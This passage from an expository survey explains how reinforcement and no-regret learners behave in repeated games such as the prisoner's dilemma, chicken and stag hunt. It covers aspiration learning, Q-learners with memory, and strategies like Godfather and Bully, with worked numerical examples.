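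Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, found a rule with a more surprising result. Agents that follow it spend most of their time in whichever state has the highest total payoff, even if that state is not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that state is mutual cooperation. The rule has only two moods:

- A content agent repeats its usual action, except that it experiments with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. If its action or payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent.
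- A discontent agent chooses at random, and after each round it settles on what it has just done with probability ε^(1 − payoff).

Marden and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. If two discontent agents happen to cooperate, each settles with probability ε^(1/2), so both settle with probability ε, or 0.1% when ε = 0.001. If both defect, each settles with probability ε^(2/3), so both settle with probability ε^(4/3), or 0.01%. The joint probability is also 0.01% if only one defects. Multiplying the probabilities adds their exponents, so the agents favour the state with the highest total payoff, although neither knows what the other receives.

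Mutual cooperation is therefore ten times as likely as each of the three other outcomes, and the agents spend about 77% of their settled time in it. To raise this to 97%, ε must fall to one in a million. A settled pair then waits about 500 billion rounds for its next experiment, and so does a pair that starts in mutual defection.

Other rules can also be slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in games where each player has two actions, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to reach even an approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

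The result of Marden and colleagues is also weaker evidence for cooperation among self-interested learners than it first appears. When a content agent tries defecting against a cooperator, it receives 2/3 instead of 1/2. A learner that wanted a higher payoff would keep defecting, but with ε = 0.001, this agent becomes discontent 90% of the time. It sees only its own payoffs but doesn't reliably try to increase them, so it is not a feedback-only learner in the full sense. This is not a flaw for the rule's intended engineering uses, such as controlling the turbines of a wind farm, where a single designer sets every agent's rule and cares only about total power.

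In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) examined what happens when one player in a prisoner's dilemma does not follow the rule. The payoffs were 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If that player always cooperates, the other learns to defect. If that player chooses at random, the other almost never stays settled.

A self-interested player can raise its own payoff by following the same rule but being more reluctant to settle for low payoffs. If it is twice as reluctant as its partner, the long-run outcome maximises the total with its own payoff counted twice. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, but the reluctant player defecting against a cooperator scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so in the long run it exploits its partner. Shah and Marden also prove that for every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff, there is some game in which a player can gain by switching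 to a different rule.

### Learning without regret

A different kind of guarantee concerns how well a learner does for itself, whatever the other players do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines a learner's *best-in-hindsight regret*, also called external regret, as

(total payoff of the best single action − total payoff received) / number of rounds.

The first total is what the learner would have received by taking that one action in every round, with everyone else's actions unchanged. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret falls to zero or below as the rounds go on, against any opponents.

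Learners can achieve this while seeing only their own payoffs. The main difficulty is estimating what payoffs the untried actions would have given. A learner that takes an action with probability 10% and receives 2 can divide the payoff by the probability and record 20 for that action, and 0 for the others. These records are far off in any single round but correct on average. The learner then chooses actions with better records more often, while still exploring a little at random. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 5, the best bound that Hartline quotes guarantees an expected regret below 0.1 per round after about 24,000 rounds, which is much shorter than the waiting times of trial-and-error learning.

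*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each action, it measures how much the learner could have gained by switching to a single alternative every time it took that action. A learner with no swap regret also has no best-in-hindsight regret, but the reverse is not always true. The difference affects how far an opponent can manipulate the learner.

When all players learn in this way, their play need not approach a Nash equilibrium, but it does approach a broader kind called *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, in the game of chicken with a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 4, a mediator can toss a coin to decide who fights and who yields. The player told to yield gets 0 and would get −0.5 by fighting, while the player told to fight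 gets 3 and would get 1.5 by yielding. Both therefore obey, and each averages 1.5, compared with 0.375 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, players need only prefer following their instructions over committing to one fixed action before hearing them. Hartline gives the proof that play has no swap regret exactly when the frequencies of the players' joint actions form a correlated equilibrium, and no best-in-hindsight regret exactly when they form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players do not need an actual mediator, because their shared history of play can coordinate them.

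This is a strong general result, but it rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, compare what a learner received with what it would have received by always defecting. Defecting would have brought 2 more in each round where both players cooperated, and 1 more in each round where only the learner did. So

regret = 2 × (share of rounds in which both cooperated) + 1 × (share in which only the learner cooperated).

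The share of rounds in which the learner cooperates therefore cannot exceed its regret. If its regret is below 0.1, it cooperates in fewer than 10% of rounds, and if its regret goes to zero, so does its cooperation. Two learners whose regret goes to zero end up with a payoff of 1 each. The same holds for swap regret, because defection is better in every round regardless of what the learner did in the others.

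Two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, each receive 3 and have a regret of 2 in every round, because regret is calculated as if constant defection would earn 5 every round without retaliation. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use this example to argue that external regret is the wrong measure when opponents respond to what a player does. The Q-learner with one round of memory partly avoids this mistake, because its estimate for defecting includes the value of the situation that follows.

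*Policy regret* is meant to correct the measure by comparing a player's payoff with what it would have received by behaving differently, given how the others would have reacted. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, showed that in some cases any play with low regret of one kind must have high regret of the other. They also found that this conflict disappears when the opponents use learning algorithms from a wide class. But as Liu and colleagues point out, this result assumes that the opponents' strategies do not depend much on recent moves, which excludes tit-for-tat.

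Liu and colleagues' version allows such opponents, and two tit-for-tat players have vanishing regret under it. But no learner can guarantee low regret of this kind without limits on how the other players use their memory. Against grim trigger, for example, a learner that defects once to find out what happens permanently loses the other player's cooperation.

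## What happens when feedback-only learners meet each other

Two no-regret learners end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma because each compares its payoffs with what constant defection would have earned. Some simpler learners instead judge each payoff against a fixed *aspiration level*, repeating actions that meet it and moving away from actions that don't. Two such learners can settle into permanent cooperation, although each sees only its own payoffs.

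### Learning from satisfaction

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed the standard model of this kind of learning in 1955. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied it to social dilemmas in 2002, and Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated and extended their work. Each player cooperates with some probability. After each round, it converts its payoff into a stimulus s between −1 and 1:

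s = (payoff − aspiration level) / (largest distance between any payoff and the aspiration level).

It then adjusts q, the probability of the action it has just taken. The learning rate l, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change:

- If s is zero or positive, new q = q + l × s × (1 − q).
- If s is negative, new q = q + l × s × q.

Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level is 2, the learning rate l is 0.5, and both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating. If both cooperate, each gets 3, which is above the aspiration level, so each player's chance of cooperating rises to 62.5%. If both defect, each gets 1, which is below the aspiration level, so each moves away from defecting and its chance of cooperating also rises to 62.5%. If only one defects, the defector's payoff of 4 reinforces defection and the cooperator's payoff of 0 discourages cooperation, so both players'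 chances of cooperating fall to 25%. The rule is therefore a gradual version of win-stay, lose-shift.

On average, these changes move the players towards a low level of cooperation. If both cooperate with probability p, a round of matching moves raises p by l(1 − p)/2 and a round of mismatched moves lowers it by lp. The two effects, weighted by how often each kind of round occurs, cancel when 2p² + 2p = 1, or p ≈ 0.37.

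But the players don't stay there forever. Each round of joint cooperation cuts a player's remaining chance of defecting by a quarter, which makes another such round more likely. If each player starts with a 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that neither ever defects again is about 44%. If each starts at 50%, it is under 1%, but they get repeated chances to begin a lasting run of cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues report a proof that such a pair ends up cooperating with probability 1. Macy and Flache call this process "stochastic collusion", and Flache and Macy (2002) found that another well-known model of learning, Roth and Erev's payoff-matching model, also predicts it.

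How long pairs take to reach cooperation depends heavily on the learning rate. With l = 0.5, nearly all of the pairs that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the pairs still had only around a 37% chance of cooperating after more than two million rounds, because slow learners need a much longer run of mutual cooperation by chance. The proof holds for both rates, but few real relationships would last long enough for slow learners to reach the outcome it describes.

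The aspiration level determines which outcomes can lock in:

| Aspiration level (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 3 and 4 | None | The players never settle |
| Between 1 and 3 | Both cooperate | Mutual cooperation |
| Between 0 and 1 | Both cooperate; both defect | Either may lock in |
| Below 0 | All four | Any may lock in |

Players with low aspirations can settle into cooperation, but occasional mistakes seem to undermine it. With an aspiration level of 0.5 and a 90% starting chance of cooperating, about 70% of pairs locked into cooperation and 30% into defection. When Izquierdo and colleagues made the players occasionally choose the wrong action, their simulations suggested that only mutual defection was stochastically stable. One mistaken defection disturbs a cooperating pair, because the defector gets 4 and the victim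 gets 0. If one player in a defecting pair cooperates by mistake, the partner is rewarded for defecting and the cooperator is punished. The pair moves towards cooperation only if both players make the mistake together.

Mistakes do less lasting damage when the aspiration level is 2. At a mistake rate of one in a thousand, fast learners (l = 0.5) occasionally stopped cooperating but soon resumed. Somewhat slower learners (l = 0.25) usually took many rounds to recover.

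Real aspirations probably change with experience. In *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, Flache and Macy (2006) let the aspiration level drift towards the average of recent payoffs. After a long run of cooperation, players came to expect a payoff of 3, so another 3 hardly rewarded them and a single 0 punished them more. Cooperation broke down, aspirations fell, and 3 became satisfying again, so cooperation could return. Flache and Macy contrast this with a theory in which repeated violations of a norm of solidarity ruin a relationship permanently. They concede that this permanent decline matches laboratory experiments better than the steady recovery their basic learning model predicts.

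Cooperation between aspiration learners depends on their settling for a satisfactory payoff instead of looking for a higher one. Against a partner who always cooperates, a player with an aspiration level of 2 is satisfied with both the 3 it gets from cooperating and the 4 it would get from defecting, so it may lock into cooperating. A Q-learner estimates which action is better, so if its estimates are accurate, it will cooperate only when cooperating is the better action.

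### Which strategies last between Q-learners

Researchers have studied Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma since at least 1996, when Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites published simulations of them. Geng and colleagues give an exact test of which strategies can last when two such learners remember one round. They assume that both learners follow some strategy and, in each of the four possible situations, compare the long-run value of the prescribed action with the value of taking the other action once and then returning to the strategy. If the prescribed action is strictly better in all four situations, the strategy is asymptotically stable for small enough exploration rates. If it is worse in any of them, the learner's own estimates will lead it away from the strategy.

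The table shows these values for the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each cell gives the value of cooperating, then the value of defecting, with the prescribed action in bold.

| Last round | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | **20** / 19.2 | **20** / 3 | **20** / 11.1 |
| Only the partner defected | 15.2 / **18** | −1 / **0** | 20 / **11.1** |
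| Only the learner defected | 15.2 / **18** | −1 / **0** | **8.9** / 0 |
| Both defected | **20** / 19.2 | −1 / **0** | 8.9 / **0** |

The first case is win-stay, lose-shift. After both players have made the same move, the partner will cooperate. If the learner defects once, it gets b and then 0 over two rounds instead of b − c twice, so cooperating is better if γ > c/(b − c), which is the threshold of 1/2 already given for this game. After a mismatch, the partner will defect, and the learner should defect too, because that restores cooperation in the next round, whereas cooperating costs c and delays the recovery. Defecting after a mismatch is better for every γ, so γ > c/(b − c) is the only condition. Since γ is below 1, this condition can be met only if the benefit of help is more than twice its cost.

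With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for γ is 1, so defecting is always better, though its advantage shrinks as patience increases. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 30.2. At γ = 0.99, the values are 300 and 300.02.

Grim trigger is easier to sustain. After mutual cooperation, it requires only γ > c/b, which is 1/3 in this example. After any other history, the partner will defect, so helping would just waste c. Geng and colleagues find a similar threshold among strangers who know one another only by reputation.

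Tit-for-tat is not a resting point for two Q-learners. A partner who plays tit-for-tat responds only to the learner's latest move. Whatever happened in the previous round, cooperating now costs c and changes the partner's next move from defection to cooperation, which is worth γb. The learner therefore does best to cooperate in every situation if γ > c/b, and to defect in every situation if γ < c/b. Tit-for-tat instead requires it to cooperate in two of the situations and defect in the other two. When γ is high, each learner's estimates push it towards always cooperating, but that is not a resting point either, because defecting against a partner who always cooperates is worth c more. Tit-for-tat can still be a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium does not require choices to be optimal after histories that never occur. A Q-learner that explores, however, encounters those histories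 and learns from them.

Learners can also choose between whole strategies instead of single moves. In another simulation by Geng and colleagues, with b = 5 and c = 1, each learner chose from 100 strategies that set one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Starting from random choices, the population moved first to always defect, then to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat, which forgave 24% of defections. It then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating and the reverse of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

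### A stable strategy that produces little cooperation

A strategy can pass the test and still produce very little cooperation, because learners continue to explore. Suppose each learner picks an action at random in 1% of rounds, so that it takes its lower-rated action in 0.5% of rounds. Two grim-trigger players then leave mutual cooperation about once every 100 rounds. They return only when both explore by cooperating in the same round, which happens about once every 40,000 rounds. Over a long period, both cooperate in only 0.25% of rounds. With the same exploration rate, two win-stay, lose-shift players both cooperate in about 98% of rounds.

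This matters most for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Win-stay, lose-shift is unavailable with these payoffs, so grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy among the three symmetric ones that can last. Grim trigger produces hardly any cooperation unless exploration stops.

Exploration also changes the thresholds. With b = 3 and c = 1, win-stay, lose-shift requires γ above 0.65 when the exploration rate is 10% and above 0.89 when it is 20%. Beyond about 23%, no discount factor is high enough. Exploration also gives grim trigger an upper limit on γ. At an exploration rate of 1%, learners with γ above about 0.995 abandon it because they are patient enough to keep cooperating after a breakdown, hoping the partner will explore at the right moment.

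The strategy of always defecting remains stable at every value of γ. The conditions on γ show when cooperation can last, but not how two learners that begin by defecting could reach it.

### From constant defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues proved that two feedback-only learners can learn to cooperate with each other, at least when they share one table of estimates. The learners first adopt an intermediate strategy called *lose-shift*, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects otherwise. The work was partly motivated by pricing algorithms, which might similarly learn to keep prices high.

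For example, suppose b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, there is no exploration, and both players have just defected. After mutual defection, their initial estimates are 8 for defecting and 5 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, the estimates are 18 for defecting and 15 for cooperating. Defecting also has the higher estimate after rounds in which only one player cooperated.

1. **Always defect.** Both players defect and get 0, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls by 1% per round. The estimate for cooperating stays at 5 because neither player tries it. After 47 rounds, the estimate for defecting has dropped below 5.
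2. **Lose-shift.** The players now cooperate after mutual defection. After mutual cooperation they still rate defecting higher, so they alternate between the two. Each defection brings 0 and leads back to a situation with lower estimates. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 18 to 16.8, 15.8 and then 14.9, which is below the 15 for cooperating.
3. **Win-stay, lose-shift.** The players cooperate after mutual cooperation too. Their estimate for doing so climbs from 15 towards its true value of 20, while the estimate for defecting stays at 14.9. They never defect again.

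The process takes 53 rounds. It works because the starting estimates are optimistic in the right places. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to be higher than the value of defecting forever, which is 0 here. If it started at −1, the players would defect forever. This estimate also has to be below about 9.5, the value that defecting after mutual cooperation approaches while the players alternate. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation has to be between 9.5 and 20, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues broke one of their conditions in simulations, the players did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

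Optimistic estimates can arise naturally. A partner who moves at random cooperates half the time, so a learner that has met only such a partner would estimate the value of defecting at 15 and cooperating at 14 in every situation. It would defect, but both estimates would be far above the value of mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small neural network against a random player for 500 rounds and then against itself. It switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps.

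They also proved a version of the result with exploration. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. But "cooperative" in this theorem includes lose-shift, and two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round. They average 1 each in the donation game, half of what steady cooperation would earn. In simulations, the players never learned to cooperate when they took their lower-rated action 20% of the time, because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer a resting point at that exploration rate.

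### Two separate learners

Sharing one table of estimates removes most of the difficulty. Without exploration, the two players always make the same move, so neither ever cooperates while the other defects. If each had its own table, the first to rate cooperation higher than defection would probably meet a defector and get −1, which would lower its estimate for cooperating again. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the shared table.

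Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations from *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, in which separate learners cooperated most of the time. The learners kept switching between strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift.

Geng and colleagues observed a similar move to cooperation among learners that each kept their own table. They used b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, and set the initial estimates so that defecting looked better in every situation. The exploration rate fell gradually from 100% to 1%. Over 100 runs, the learners typically went from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift, even though always defect is asymptotically stable.

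Random variation in the learners' experience makes this possible. In these simulations, each learner plays a batch of rounds and then updates its estimates using the batch's average results. In a small batch, the partner may have cooperated unusually often in the few rounds when the learner did, which makes cooperating look better than it normally is. Such coincidences tend to average out in a large batch, because the random fluctuations are proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of rounds in a batch.

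Geng and colleagues worked out the effect of batch size for learners with a shared table in a stag hunt with T = 2, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. A learner that tries cooperating gets 4 if its partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise, so cooperating looks better than defecting once the partner has cooperated in more than about a quarter of the attempts. With a learning rate of 0.1, their formula implies that adding ten rounds to each batch multiplies the typical wait to escape from defection by about 500 and the typical wait to fall out of cooperation by more than 10¹⁷⁰. Learners with small batches therefore reach cooperation sooner and tend to stay there.

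Noise helps cooperation in this stag hunt because cooperation is risk-dominant, as 4 + 0 is more than 2 + 1. But among aspiration learners with low aspirations, occasional mistakes hurt cooperation, leaving mutual defection as the only stochastically stable outcome.

### Learners that cannot retaliate

So far, Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma have sustained cooperation only by remembering their partner's last move. Without that memory, a learner cannot punish its partner for defecting. Geng and colleagues show that cooperation can still be stable if defection damages something both players share.

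In their example, help is worth 5 when the environment is good and 2 when it is degraded, and the helper always gives up 1. The next round's environment is good if both players cooperate and degraded otherwise. Each learner sees only the state of the environment. If both otherwise always cooperate, a player that defects saves 1 now but lowers the value of its partner's help in the next round from 5 to 2, a loss of 3γ. Cooperating is therefore better in both environments if γ > 1/3, which makes unconditional cooperation stable, although it never is in an ordinary repeated donation game.

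This mechanism weakens in larger groups. Geng and colleagues also studied a game in which k players contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 2.8 in the good environment or 1.2 in the degraded one, then shared equally. The chance that the environment degrades equals the proportion of players who defect, so a single defection raises that chance less in a bigger group. For very patient players, cooperation in both environments is stable only in groups of four or fewer. In simulations, it emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

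An ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such substitute for retaliation. Learners without memory can still cooperate for long periods, but only because their estimates are wrong. At Geng and colleagues' low-exploration resting point, two learners with the same starting estimates come to rate both actions equally. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is the higher-rated action about 97% of the time at an exploration rate of 10%, 85% at 30% and 67% at 40%, which is just below the limit of about 42%. As exploration approaches zero, a learner with γ = 0.9 estimates that defecting is worth 20, although it would be worth 30 against a partner who kept cooperating.

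When exploration is rare, almost any optimism leads the learners there. They only have to start by rating cooperation above defection, or at least above the value of permanent mutual defection. The latter is also Bertrand and colleagues' first condition. The same optimism can lead learners with memory toward a strategy that really does reward cooperation, but without memory it leads only to a lasting error.

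Goll and colleagues show how such an error can eventually correct itself. They studied two separate learners without memory, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, γ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01. Each learner cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + e^(estimate for defecting − estimate for cooperating)).

In one run, one learner began with a 90% chance of cooperating and the other with a 70% chance. Within a few hundred rounds they appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million rounds before it collapsed. One learner then mostly defected while the other cooperated about a quarter of the time, and after that the two oscillated endlessly.

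The delay is long because the learners rarely test their estimates for defecting. While both cooperate, each learner's estimate for cooperating approaches 15. The correct estimate for defecting would be 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the learner's estimate is much lower and changes only when it defects. If the gap between its two estimates is 13, it defects about once in 440,000 rounds. Each time, it receives 5 and its estimate for defecting moves 1% of the way towards 17. This narrows the gap slightly, so defections gradually become more frequent until cooperation ends.

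The oscillations arise because each learner keeps adjusting to what the other used to do. When one learner starts to cooperate more, defecting against it yields a higher payoff. The other learner defects often, so its estimate of the value of defecting rises quickly and it almost stops cooperating. That lowers the first learner's payoffs, and the two eventually switch roles. With these payoffs and this amount of randomness, the oscillations occur when γ is above about 0.75.

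Very optimistic starting values have the opposite of their earlier effect here. When both estimates began around 25, the most that any sequence of payoffs could be worth, the long cooperative phase did not occur. When either action yields a lower payoff than expected, these learners try the other, so they keep sampling both and correct any mistaken estimate for defecting.

Goll and colleagues call this metastable cooperation exploitable. They did not test it against an exploiter, but their learning rule shows how much one could gain. Suppose a learner's estimates have reached 15 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and its partner then starts defecting every round. Each time the learner cooperates, it gets 0 and lowers its estimate for cooperating by only 0.2%. That estimate takes about 1,000 rounds to fall to 2, and the partner collects 5 per round for nearly all of that time.

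## Learners among rule-followers

Learning to play against a rule-follower is simpler than learning to play against another learner, because the rule-follower's strategy stays the same while another learner's behaviour keeps changing. Some way of playing earns the most against a fixed strategy, and a learner that explores and remembers enough will usually find it. Whether it learns to cooperate depends on how the rule-follower responds to what it does.

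### Best replies to fixed strategies

The table gives the total value of always cooperating and of always defecting against five fixed strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9.

| Partner's strategy | Always cooperating | Always defecting | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | Always defect |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | Always defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | Always cooperate |
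| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | Always cooperate |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 31.1 | Always defect |

A partner that follows an unconditional rule, always cooperate or always defect, doesn't respond to the learner's moves, so the learner loses nothing later by taking the higher payoff now. It learns to defect against both, exploiting the cooperator and protecting itself from the defector. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are conditional, and they make steady cooperation worth more than twice as much as steady defection. Alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat is also worth less than steady cooperation, since the learner gets 5 and 0 in turn, worth 26.3.

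Win-stay, lose-shift is conditional too, but with these payoffs its punishment is too mild to make cooperation pay.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same best reply, but it is much easier to learn against tit-for-tat. After defecting against tit-for-tat, a learner that returns to cooperating gets 0 once and 3 in every later round, worth 27, compared with 10 for continuing to defect. After defecting against grim trigger, the learner can never recover its partner's cooperation. A learner that picks a random action in 10% of rounds defects by chance about once every 20 rounds, so it would probably lose a grim trigger player's cooperation before learning the value of that cooperation.

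Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple test for whether a learner gains by cooperating in the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. They define a partner's *degree of reciprocity*, r, as its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. Cooperating makes the partner more likely by r to cooperate in the next round, so a very patient learner gains by it if r is greater than c/b. Always cooperate and always defect both have r = 0, and tit-for-tat has r = 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner that always returns cooperation but forgives more than two thirds of defections falls below the threshold, and the learner does best by exploiting it.

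Learners do not always find the best reply. Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, paired an aspiration learner with fixed strategies for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 2% chance of making the wrong move. The learner earned more than 4.5 per round against an unconditional cooperator and about 1 against an unconditional defector, both close to the best possible. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperated only about half the time and earned about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have earned 3. This is probably because it resembles win-stay, lose-shift. After one mistaken defection against tit-for-tat, a win-stay, lose-shift player receives 5, 1 and 0 repeatedly until another mistake breaks the cycle. The learner did better against a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgave a third of defections,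 and mostly cooperated with it.

### Godfather and Bully

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested two kinds of rule-follower against Q-learners. They had in mind US radio spectrum auctions, where bidders may not talk to one another but can make threats through their bids.

- **Godfather** makes a conditional threat. It chooses a pair of moves that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and starts by playing its half. Whenever the other player fails to play the other half, Godfather responds in the next round with the move that holds that player to the least it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat.
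- **Bully** makes a stubborn demand. It works out which move would earn it the most if the other player made the best reply, and plays that move in every round. In both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, it always defects.

One of the Q-learners had no memory, and the other remembered only its own last move. Both had a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 10%. Each pair played 100 runs of 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In chicken, a lone defector got 3.5, two cooperators got 3 each, a lone cooperator got 1.5 and two defectors got 1 each. The table shows what the learner's partner earned per round.

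| Learner's partner | Prisoner's dilemma, learner without memory | Prisoner's dilemma, learner with memory | Chicken, learner without memory | Chicken, learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner without memory | 1.18 | 1.17 | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Q-learner with memory | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Bully | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 1.38 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only Godfather and the learner with memory reached mutual cooperation. Random exploration makes the learner take its lower-rated action in 5% of rounds. If it cooperates in all the others, a tit-for-tat partner should average 2.95, which is what Godfather earned. The learner therefore cooperated as fully as its exploration allowed.

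The learner needs its memory because Godfather punishes a defection one round late. Suppose a learner without memory has been cooperating and tries defecting. It gets 5, which raises its estimate for defecting. Godfather defects in the next round, but by then the learner has probably gone back to cooperating, so the resulting 0 lowers its estimate for cooperating rather than for defecting. Godfather still sometimes got this learner to cooperate, but the results varied widely between runs.

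A learner that remembers its own last move keeps separate estimates of the value of each move after cooperating and after defecting. Without exploration, if it has just cooperated, the correct values against tit-for-tat are 30 for cooperating and 29.3 for defecting. If it has just defected, they are 27 and 25.3, so cooperating is better in both situations. The learner doesn't need to remember Godfather's move, because Godfather's next move depends only on the learner's last one.

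Bully gained almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to constant defection is to defect, so Bully got 1 in 95% of rounds and 5 in the 5% when the learner explored by cooperating, an average of 1.20. Ordinary Q-learners did about as well. In chicken, the best reply to constant defection is to yield, and Bully earned more than any other partner. The learner got 1.5 in 95% of rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of about 1.48. This was half of what it could have earned with Godfather, though both partnerships were orderly. A conditional rule can also demand an unequal share, as extortion strategies do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), the learning agents came to use such strategies against simpler learners.

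Littman and Stone's preliminary investigation suggested that two learners with memory moved in and out of cooperation in chicken every few dozen rounds, although their figure of 2.87 looks like stable cooperation. The learners cooperated for a while, then tried defecting, which went well at first but badly once the other adapted, and then returned to cooperation.

Unconditional cooperation can also lead a learner to cooperate in some games. Littman and Stone included a stag hunt in which two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 2 while the cooperator got nothing. Bully's best move is to cooperate in every round, and the learner's best reply is to do the same. Bully earned 2.85 with either learner, whereas two learners without memory averaged only 1.43. Godfather failed with the learner without memory because its threat again depended on the learner being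 able to connect a punishment with an earlier move.

### A teacher that learns its own policies

Godfather requires both players' payoffs to choose its target and its punishment. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that observes its partner's moves but not its partner's rewards. It learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its actions. It estimates how well the partner is doing by swapping the two players' roles in its own value estimates. It then trains two policies, one that adds the partner's estimated value to its own and one that subtracts it.

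The agent starts with the cooperative policy. It keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what a cooperative partner would have given it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to the cooperative policy.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a learner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that shifts the probabilities of actions towards higher reward. The two played three games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the stag hunt gave each player 4 if both hunted stag. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.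 The table gives the two players' combined payoff per round at the end of training.

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

A total of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma means constant mutual defection. Any round without mutual cooperation lowers the total by at least 2, so a total of 5.99 means both players cooperated in at least about 99.5% of rounds. The same learner, with the same rewards, went from no cooperation to almost complete cooperation because its partner followed a different rule.

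When Morri and colleagues removed the switching and left only the cooperative policy, the PPO learner exploited it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned 3.7 per round and the cooperative agent 0.7, so the learner must have defected in roughly three rounds out of four. This is expected, because defecting is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator.

Switching worked less well in a two-player game much like the river-cleaning game that Mohamed and colleagues used. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, although results varied widely between runs. Either agent can zap the other, which disables it for five rounds so that it cannot clean, and the switching agent used this as its punishment. Retaliation helps less when the players' main problem is dividing up work and the punishment stops the work.

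The switching agent learns how to cooperate and how to defect, but it chooses between them by a rule that stays fixed whatever its payoffs, so it is not a feedback-only learner. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, had earlier applied a similar idea to the learning process itself. Their agent learns a policy that maximises the combined payoff and tests statistically whether its partner is learning one too. If the partner fails the test, the agent punishes it for one episode of 20 rounds. They also built an exploiter that simulated the test and defected only when it expected to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, this exploiter ended up cooperating.

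### Whether learners borrow their order

These experiments suggest an argument that stable cooperation requires at least one rule-follower. On this argument, a learner cooperates only if its partner's behavior depends on the learner's. Only a rule-follower will keep responding in this way, because a learner stops as soon as another behavior brings more reward.

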